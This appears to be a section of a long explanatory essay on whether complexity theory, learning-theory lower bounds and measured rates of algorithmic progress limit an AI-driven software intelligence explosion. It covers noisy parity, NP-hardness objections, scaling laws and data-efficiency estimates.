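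Wolpert's average gives every labeling equal weight. Almost all labelings, like almost all Boolean functions, are random noise, with no description much shorter than the full list of labels. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections, most of the labelings took up far less space than the full list. This let them rule out, with extremely high confidence, that these labelings had been picked at random from all possible ones.

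### How a better prior reduces the data needed

A learner's prior is how plausible it considers each rule before seeing any data. Suppose a learner has to label 90% of all 30-bit inputs correctly. If every labeling is possible, it has to see the labels of at least 80% of the inputs, about 860 million, because it will get half of the rest wrong. Now suppose it knows that the correct rule is one of 1,000 candidates. A candidate that mislabels more than 10% of the inputs has less than a 90% chance of matching each random example. After 110 examples, the chance that any such candidate has matched them all is below 1%.

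Learning still requires some minimum amount of data. Each binary label provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes at least ten examples. No prior can supply arbitrary facts, such as other people's phone numbers, so a model must either receive them as data or look them up when it needs them.

A prior doesn't have to rule anything out. It can give each rule a weight P, with all the weights adding up to 1. Goldblum and colleagues use a theorem that limits how much higher the error on new data can be than the error on m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

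√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

Guaranteeing a difference of at most five percentage points with 99% probability takes about 140,000 examples for a rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a better prior gives the same rule a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 15,000 are enough. Other rules must then have lower weights and will take more data to learn, but this does no harm if they never turn out to be correct.

Neural networks already seem to have a widely useful prior. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about ad clicks and flight delays into images and trained networks designed for vision on them. They proved that these networks would predict new rows well, although the tables had no visual structure. Even untrained language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones.

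Part of AI researchers' work is finding better priors, so these theorems don't cap the gains from better software. Choosing between priors doesn't take much data either. About 4,000 held-out examples are enough to measure the accuracy of a million learning programs to within five percentage points each, with 99% confidence, though running that many programs would take a lot of compute.

### The comparison with children

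Children learn language from far fewer words than AI systems do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts a child's input at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the total by age 13 at about 100 million, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts it between 100 million and 1 billion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 15,000 times the highest of these estimates.

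Children therefore provide a kind of upper bound on the data needed to learn a language. No theorem can show that every learner needs trillions of words, because billions of people have managed with fewer. This doesn't establish how much computation such learning takes. A brain may do far more computation per word than a language model does, which is why Davidson and Houlden's ceiling estimate also compares computation.

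The most common objection is that evolution has already done much of the learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters in an alphabet of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Llama 3's training text takes up about 32 terabytes, even at 17 bits per token. Children can't inherit nearly that much knowledge, but they could inherit a much better way of learning. Evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find it, and AI researchers might have to repeat part of that search, but only once, since they can copy a good learning algorithm into every later model.

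Counting only words leaves out other input that children receive. They see and touch what people are talking about, and others respond to what they say. The organizers of the BabyLM challenge, quoted in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), list such input among the possible reasons for human efficiency, along with innate biases about language. But no single sense can explain the whole difference, since children blind from birth also learn to speak.

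BabyLM, which began in 2023, is a competition to train the best language model on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising improvements have come from changes to the models' design and training objective. *Baby Scale* (2026) trains models on speech that individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. With more of this speech, the models' grammar improved acceptably. Their grasp of meaning and of facts about the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text, perhaps because children learn much of this from experience other than speech.

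The more language children have heard, the less additional input they need to learn a new word. Language models don't speed up this way, even when researchers train them on speech addressed to children, so the choice of text can't be the only reason for the difference.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Llama 3 knows far more facts than any 13-year-old. Nobody has measured how many tokens a model would need to gain only a teenager's abilities.

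### How many gradients training takes

A program that has enough examples still has to find good parameters. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the parameters step by step using the gradient, which is how the error would change with each parameter. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved how many gradients it takes to reach a point where the gradient has a length of at most ε, so that the error is almost flat.

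In this model of computation, the program can get information about the error function only through queries. Each query specifies a point and returns a noisy gradient, which is correct on average and has a variance of at most σ². The starting error is at most Δ above the minimum, and L limits how quickly the gradient changes between points.

Without noise, about ΔL/ε² steps are enough to shrink the gradient to length ε. While the gradient is longer than that, a step of the right size reduces the error by at least ε²/(2L), and the error can't fall by more than Δ in total. With noise, the program has to average about σ²/ε² gradients for each step, for the same reason that it takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by ε. The total is then on the order of ΔLσ²/ε⁴ gradients.

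Arjevani and colleagues proved that no program can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their hard functions, the parameters must be found in order, and each gradient reveals at most the next one that needs to change. Noise hides that parameter in all but about one in σ²/ε² queries. Making the final gradient ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many queries.

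The requirement falls to the order of 1/ε³ if the program can evaluate the same random example at two different points and the example's gradient changes smoothly between them. Reaching a gradient ten times smaller then takes 1,000 times as many queries. Existing algorithms achieve this rate, and Arjevani and colleagues also proved it optimal.

Nothing suggests that language models' error functions have such hidden paths. For bowl-shaped (convex) functions, on the order of 1/ε² queries are enough. For functions whose second derivatives also change smoothly, some algorithms need only about 1/ε^3.5 queries, none of them paired. Better designs and starting points can also reduce Δ, L and σ. Halving all three would cut the theorem's minimum number of queries to a sixteenth.

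More importantly, developers want a model that predicts well, not a small gradient. The error can be almost flat where predictions are still poor, and a model can predict well while its gradient is still fairly large. The theorem sets no minimum on the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance. It also treats the error function as fixed, but developers often change it, for example by training a model to imitate a better one.

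### Parity with noise

For some tasks, a few examples contain all the necessary information, but nobody knows how to extract it in reasonable time. In the parity problem, someone secretly chooses some of n positions. Each example is a random string of n bits, labeled by whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s.

If all the labels are correct, the secret choice is easy to find. Each example is an equation about it, and a program can solve about n such equations by elimination, the method taught in school. Suppose instead that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. For n = 1,000, about 3,000 examples are still almost certainly enough to identify the secret choice, because the right choice disagrees with about 10% of the labels and each wrong one disagrees with about half. But exhaustive search means checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

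Elimination fails because it adds up many labels, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that a sum of s labels, each with error rate η, is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. For 500 labels and 10% noise, this probability exceeds 1/2 by less than 10⁻⁴⁸. By the coin calculation, a program would need about 10⁹⁸ such sums to detect the difference. It could instead pick 1,000 examples at random, but all their labels would be correct only about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

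Blum and colleagues' algorithm does slightly better than exhaustive search as n grows. It collects far more examples than it takes to determine the answer, so it can combine them in small groups whose sums still carry a usable signal. Both its running time and its number of examples grow as 2^(O(n/log n)).

Programs that use only statistical queries face an unconditional lower bound. Each query returns, to within τ, the fraction of all examples that have some property, such as a 1 in the first position and the label "odd". The program never sees individual examples. Parities are hard to learn this way because any two different choices of positions give the same label for exactly half of all strings, so any single statistic has nearly the same value for almost every choice.

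To do noticeably better than guessing, a program needs at least 2^(n/3)/2 queries, or answers so precise that 1/τ is at least that large. For n = 1,000, this number is about 10¹⁰⁰. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) points out that the bound applies even when every label is correct, a case that elimination solves easily. Elimination avoids the bound because it works with individual examples.

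Gradient descent is close to a statistical query method, since a gradient is an average over examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that gradient descent faces the same bound when its gradients are imprecise. If the secret choice is five positions out of 1,000, there are about 8 trillion possibilities. In principle, 43 correct labels could distinguish them, but statistical query methods can't do much better than trying every possibility. However, gradient descent can learn parities efficiently with sufficiently precise gradients and an unusual network.

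No one has proved that noisy parity is hard for every program. Its hardness is an assumption, which *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls foundational in cryptography. The same paper describes as open whether the assumption follows from the worst-case hardness of some other problem. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) cites a stronger conjecture, that the problem stays hard even when the noise rate shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

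The satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 don't obviously refute this assumption. Writing the example with 1,000 positions as a 3-SAT formula takes about 500 extra variables for each of 3,000 labels, or 1.5 million in all. Adding that many variables cancels the benefit of the new algorithms, as Computational Complexity noted about the traveling salesman problem. But the evidence for this assumption is largely that attempts to refute it have failed, and the same was true of the hypotheses refuted in October.

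Noisy parity is unusual because partial learning doesn't improve predictions. A learner that has found all but one of the chosen positions still predicts no better than chance, so it gets no sign that it is close. In most tasks that developers care about, partial learning improves performance. For example, a language model that learns a little grammar immediately predicts the next word slightly better.

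Better data can also make parity easy to learn. Suppose each example shows, after every bit, whether the number of 1s in the chosen positions so far is odd. If a 1 changes this running result, its position is a chosen one. If the results are correct, 17 examples are enough to identify the chosen positions among 1,000 with 99% probability.

### Scaling laws are measurements

Forecasts of AI progress often use scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to measurements of particular methods. They describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its parameters, training data or computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes these empirical laws from theorems and notes that a scaling law may summarize behavior without fully explaining its cause. Because a scaling law shows what a known method achieves, it is closer to an upper bound on the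 data and training steps that learning requires than to a lower bound.

The error at which these curves usually level off resembles a lower bound. Researchers interpret it as the unpredictability of the text itself, and no system can predict text better than its true unpredictability allows. But nobody knows that value. The level in a fitted curve is only an estimate that depends on the chosen formula and data.

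Some better methods shift the whole curve, so developers can reach the same performance with, say, half the computing at every scale. Others make the curve steeper, so the reduction in computing grows with the size of the training run. In experiments described by Epoch AI, transformers needed 6.3 times less computing than LSTMs, an older design, in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The reduction grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in computing. These were tiny runs, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues up to the scale of current models, which is many factors of ten larger.

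Better data can have effects of similar size. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 30 to 40 times less computing to train. This doesn't count the computing used to train BERT itself, so the method reduces the computing needed to reproduce an ability that already exists. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent progress in software came from better data, including text written by other models, but isn't sure the numbers support this.

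Sample-complexity bounds don't limit such gains, because they assume random examples. Suppose a program has to find an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. If it learns from numbers drawn uniformly at random, each labeled as above or below the cutoff, it needs about 2,300 of them to succeed 99% of the time. If it can choose which numbers to have labeled, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only nine.

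## The objection that intelligence needs intractable problems solved

The limits on multiplication, attention and learning each apply to one kind of computation, but an older objection to an intelligence explosion applies to all of AI research. Planning, design and drawing conclusions from data all involve NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as 3-SAT. If P and NP differ, no program can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time. According to this objection, AI systems that improve their own software should therefore soon meet problems that more intelligence can't solve, and progress should stall.

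JoshuaZ, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, based a careful version of this argument on problems in computer design. One is graph coloring, which means using as few colors as possible to color the points of a network so that linked points differ. A compiler, which translates code into a chip's instructions, faces this problem when it assigns values to the chip's few fastest storage slots. Two values needed at the same time can't share a slot, just as linked points can't share a color. Circuit design involves variants of another problem, the traveling salesman problem. Both problems are NP-hard, so JoshuaZ thought that designers of new hardware and software might quickly reach diminishing returns.

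JoshuaZ also addressed approximate solutions. Suppose a company wants as few depots as possible, with every customer near at least one. A method from the 1970s repeatedly adds the depot that serves the most customers not yet served. For a million customers, it never uses more than about 14 times the smallest possible number of depots. If P and NP differ, no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably better factor as the number of customers grows. JoshuaZ saw such results as a sign that researchers very quickly get close to the best possible approximation.

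JoshuaZ saw little room for large gains in common tasks such as multiplying numbers or matrices, and the algorithms of 2026 have not yet provided any in practice. JoshuaZ conceded that nearly all the important limits are conjectural, and considered the argument a reason for more research rather than a decisive objection. One of the conjectures, ETH, has since turned out to be false, but this gives no faster method for the traveling salesman problem.

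### Yampolskiy's limits on self-improvement

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) draws the stronger conclusion that if P and NP differ, some problems will always be solvable only approximately, and any better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. Progress on these problems would then end if the stock of chips were fixed.

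Yampolskiy also collects several other possible limits, including a proof by Matt Mahoney about programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves. Anyone can reconstruct the nth version from the first version and the number n, so the nth version contains only about log₂ n more bits of information than the first. After a million rewrites, that is about 20 bits. But this measure ignores the computation needed to work something out. By this measure, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it started with little more than the rules of chess and became a superhuman player by playing against itself.

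Rice's theorem implies another limit: no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavior, such as playing good chess. A system that searched through all possible programs therefore could not reliably recognize the better ones. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a purpose avoid this problem, though it can still be hard to decide whether a change that improves chess play but worsens poker play is an improvement overall.

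Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem too. This is a contradiction only if "can't solve" means "can't solve in any amount of time". A program that would need a century to solve a problem directly might take a week to write another that solves it in an hour, and takeoff models concern such gains in speed.

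### Hard problems with easy instances

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs the objection as an argument that intelligent agents must solve NP-hard problems, which are solvable only when they are small. According to this argument, the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it gains only slightly more, and these small gains never add up to much. Gwern considers every step questionable or false.

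Cases that arise in practice can be much easier than the worst case, so the claim that only small problems are solvable is wrong. For the traveling salesman problem, the best known method with a worst-case guarantee takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which for 85,900 cities is a number with nearly 26,000 digits. Yet researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points from a chip-production problem, an application close to JoshuaZ's own example.

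They did so by computing a lower bound for that one set of points. A program first relaxes the rules, for example by allowing half of one road and half of another. The shortest "tour" under the relaxed rules is easy to compute, and it can't be longer than the shortest real one. The program then adds rules that exclude impossible tours, raising the bound until it equals the length of the best real tour found so far.

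This also contradicts Yampolskiy's claim that only hardware can improve solutions. The largest problem of this kind solved by 1954 had 49 cities. The author Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, estimates that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. If real problems behaved like the worst case, a trillionfold increase in computing would have added only 40 cities.

Satisfiability solvers have had similar success. A modern solver guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values the conditions now force, and continues until every condition holds or two of them conflict. After each conflict, it adds a condition that prevents the same conflict from recurring. In 2012, Jussi Rintanen reported that a solver for planning problems had solved a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. It never took back a guess, so this formula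 was easy despite its size. The solver also proved that no setting satisfied another formula, with 1.12 million variables and 108 million conditions. Rintanen called these extreme cases and said that more typical formulas had fewer than 2 million variables.

Similar solvers can fail on tiny formulas. One such formula, with 420 variables, states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. Most solvers reason by resolution, a rule that combines two conditions into a third. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting such formulas by resolution takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis, but it covers only resolution. A person can see that the formula is false by counting the pigeons and holes, and a solver that can count also refutes it quickly. A better way of reasoning, which more intelligence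 might supply, can therefore get around the limit.

Training neural networks is NP-hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three simple units can fit a given set of examples. Developers nonetheless train networks with billions of parameters. They use far larger networks than the task requires, accept an imperfect fit, and work with highly structured data.

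### How good an approximate answer can be

JoshuaZ's point about approximation has become stronger since OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many problems, guaranteeing even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does is NP-hard. One such problem is dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and no efficient method can guarantee 88% if P and NP differ.

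But guarantees also concern the worst case. A 1976 method for the traveling salesman problem guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one, provided that detours never shorten a trip. Programs that offer no guarantee often do much better. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum.

Even a perfect algorithm could therefore shorten the tour by less than a twentieth of a percent. Yampolskiy's example of checkers is similar, since a program that already plays perfectly can't improve. Such limits apply to tasks that existing software does almost perfectly, so they don't show that AI research is close to its limit.

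*10 quick takes about AGI*, a later LessWrong post, adds that one can often avoid the hard problem. If a compiler can't find a good assignment of values to storage slots, it can move some values to slower memory or rewrite the code so that it needs fewer slots at a time. The post concludes that complexity theory sets no practical bound on what AI can do, which is too strong because some tasks can't be done without solving the hard problem.

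### Whether small advantages matter

Exponential growth does make extra efficiency less useful. With a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency allows only ten more cities. If the number of steps on typical problems grows as 1.01ⁿ instead, the same gain allows about 700 more. Yampolskiy also notes that descriptions of growth rates can omit large constant factors. Gwern adds that a capable agent can acquire more computing, but this reply doesn't apply to a software-only explosion, which assumes a fixed stock of chips.

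Even a small advantage can decide a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Ratings predict the average score between two players, and this gap implies that Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen. If it won each game with that probability, with no draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Playing chess perfectly on ever larger boards takes exponential time, but this limits both players and doesn't make them equal.

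Similarly, a shipping company that spends $97 for every $100 it earns would raise its profit from $3 to nearly $4 by cutting its costs by 1%. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem efficiently to defeat humanity. They would only need imperfect methods that were better than people's.

These examples show how AI could have large effects even if its abilities rose only a little, but not that software progress would accelerate. That depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

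Naam's version of the objection assumes that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², and that an AI system is twice as intelligent as the team that built it. The system can then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the system's own intelligence, so no intelligence explosion occurs. Gwern objects that the system could copy itself and get a successor with 100% of its intelligence.

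A copy doesn't produce growth either, but the successor can build on earlier work instead of starting again. If "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research, as in the graph Naam endorsed, the N² assumption implies that each doubling requires four times as much cumulative effort, which is equivalent to setting the returns to research, r, to 0.5. Progress would continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

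The objection depends on the value of r, which NP-hardness doesn't determine. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite imply that a doubling takes only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much cumulative effort. They come from years when researchers were already dealing with intractable problems in scheduling, compiling and training. If such problems slowed the research, the estimates already include the effect, but they can't show whether the remaining problems will be harder.

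### Tasks that gain little from intelligence

The objection is more convincing for particular tasks, such as predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Extending a useful forecast by ten days then requires initial errors 32 times smaller, and extending it by 30 days requires errors more than 30,000 times smaller. Better software can make fuller use of existing measurements, but it can't supply missing ones.

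Gwern answers with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An engineer doesn't have to predict where a drone will be in an hour if its software can correct its course many times a second. But control requires frequent feedback and a way to intervene, and nobody has achieved such control over the weather. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* raises a similar difficulty about predicting how people will react to a plan.

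Another such task is searching an unordered list. Suppose one of N entries is the right one, and a program can learn about the list only by looking at one entry at a time. It has to look at about half of them on average. No amount of intelligence helps, because the entries it has seen provide no information about which of the remaining ones is right. A quantum computer needs only about √N steps, but theorists have proved that it can't do better.

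A further result suggests that large quantum speedups need structure. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers gain only a limited advantage on yes-or-no questions about random bits, measured only by how many times a program looks at the bits. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out any advantage greater than polynomial on most inputs.

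Guessing a secret key looks like such a search. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A trillion chips, each testing a trillion keys per second, would take about 11 million years to try them all. Software a million times as efficient would reduce this to about 11 years, but adding 20 bits to the key would cancel the gain. These estimates assume that the cipher has no weakness a program can exploit, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in common use.

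Some AI research may also resemble unstructured search. If researchers can't predict whether a training method will work in a large model, they have to try it. AI systems might reduce the need for such trials. According to a comment under *10 quick takes about AGI*, machine learning has already greatly reduced the number of experiments needed in drug research and materials science. But any trials that prediction can't replace would still limit how much research as a whole could speed up. Progress would then be rapid in mathematics and code, where a computer can check results at once, and much slower wherever researchers have to wait for them.

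### Where P versus NP stands

Nobody has settled whether P equals NP, even after AI systems solved many other famous problems in 2026. Aaronson put the probability that P and NP differ at 97% before the refutation of ETH, lowered it to 95% afterwards, and raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November that the permanent has no small algebraic circuits.

Aaronson lowered his odds that P differs from NP from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1, then raised them to 24 to 1. The initial drop treats the refutation as about 1.7 times as probable if P equals NP as if they differ. That is weak evidence, and reasonably so, because the new satisfiability algorithms are still far from polynomial. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow notes that they don't come close to the speed that would give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP.

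Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof that P and NP differ. He likens searching for such a proof with language models to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

### What a proof would change

Most forecasters already assume that P and NP differ, so a proof would confirm their assumption without giving them a number to use in a takeoff model. It would rule out any polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but it wouldn't establish how large the instances must be before the problem becomes intractable. Fortnow points out that solvers and neural networks could still work well on all the problems people care about.

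If an AI system found the proof, that could affect a forecast more than the theorem itself, because it would be evidence of how well AI can do research that people had failed to do for half a century, and so of how much it might speed up AI research.

A proof that P equals NP might also have little practical effect, because the polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would need 10³⁰⁰ steps for a formula with 1,000 variables. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha expects that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice (quoted in Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

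If P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions has already been written down. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks every answer they produce. If any program finds satisfying settings in polynomial time, Levin's does too. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's can take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long. A proof that P equals NP could therefore show that Levin's program runs in polynomial time without making it more useful.

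A *practical* algorithm, by contrast, could directly find the smallest network that labels a set of examples correctly, because it is easy to check whether a small network does so. It could also find the shortest computer-checkable proof of a theorem, or the smallest circuit for a given task. JoshuaZ thought that an intelligence explosion might then be quite easy. But a forecaster who shares Aaronson's view should put the probability of such an algorithm existing below 4%, because P would have to equal NP and the algorithm would also have to be fast on problems of realistic size.

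## What past gains in AI efficiency were made of

AI researchers can get around a lower bound by switching to a computation it doesn't cover. Past AI training gives some idea of how much this can improve efficiency, because several groups have measured how fast efficiency rose, and some have traced the gains to particular changes.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

These groups mostly measure how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If that amount falls by two-thirds in a year, efficiency has tripled.

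In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a formula for a model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. To represent better software, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if each parameter and token counted for more in a newer model. In the best fit, the computing needed to reach a given error halved every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. Growth in computing contributed even more to the models' improvement.

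This method assumes that all developers have equally good software in a given year. If the developers with the most computing also have the best methods, the fit can fail to separate the two effects. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Even without that correction, the 95% confidence interval on updated data runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

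Ho and another group of colleagues later measured ability instead of prediction error. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, so no single test covers many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale, using results from models that were tested on several of them. Its main estimate is that efficiency grew about sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other analyses of the data gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

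The highest estimates come from drawing a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method to estimate gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computing. Extended over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold gain (5¹²).

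At the low end, Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure leaves out everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI includes those later stages in its overall guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

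Outsiders also have to guess how much computing companies use. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan had better information, and wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the computing for recent models by more than they did for older ones, they have underestimated how fast efficiency is growing.

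We can't calculate a yearly rate from Kaplan's statement. We would need to know how much computing went into two equally capable models from different years, and an upper limit of 10²⁶ operations isn't enough.

A curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 has a similar gap, because it doesn't separate better software from larger training runs. The curve shows how well 13 of the company's models predicted code from its own codebase before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that the error fell faster because two years of delayed research produced results all at once, just as OpenAI began to scale up its training runs again.

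### A few changes that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, such as an older optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) or an older way of representing word order, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer parts reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual gains since the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold.

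That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. By extending the curves, they estimated a 77-fold advantage at the scale of computing used in 2017 and a 352-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

Another gain came from correcting a rule for dividing additional computing between larger models and more text. The rule, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, allotted too little to text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. By 2023, this correction had increased efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

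| Change, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share of the 22,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352-fold | 59% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 13% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6-fold | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5-fold | 19% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

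The 352 figure is the least certain because it comes from extrapolating the curves of tiny training runs by about five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a model with 165 million parameters. Three innovations that help at every scale, including FlashAttention, together improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer itself improved efficiency by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

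When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the point of comparison. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models and invented nothing new, efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. But it would stay constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so part of the measured progress in software came from using existing methods in larger runs. In an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, that part would disappear if training runs stopped growing.

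In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the resulting error is probably small, and illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the better model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train the new design with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed chips would be 2.5-fold. The error is large only when methods are compared across many years of growth in computing, and Davidson thinks companies compare theirs every few months. Davidson wants companies to publish the real numbers. Epoch AI gives scale dependence more weight and thinks it makes an explosion less likely,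 but doesn't rule one out.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues could hardly have detected gains from better training text, because they compared models by their prediction error on one fixed body of text. A model trained on carefully chosen text doesn't necessarily predict ordinary web pages better.

Beren Millidge makes this point in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) by comparing two models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while the later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but few people need a model for that. Qwen3's developers made progress partly by changing what the model had to learn.

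Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better text and better model-building recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of this came from data.

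This is consistent with the finding that most of the gain came from the transformer. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' table.

Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on useless text, but a large one can absorb nearly everything and may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and a comparison of small models can't show that.

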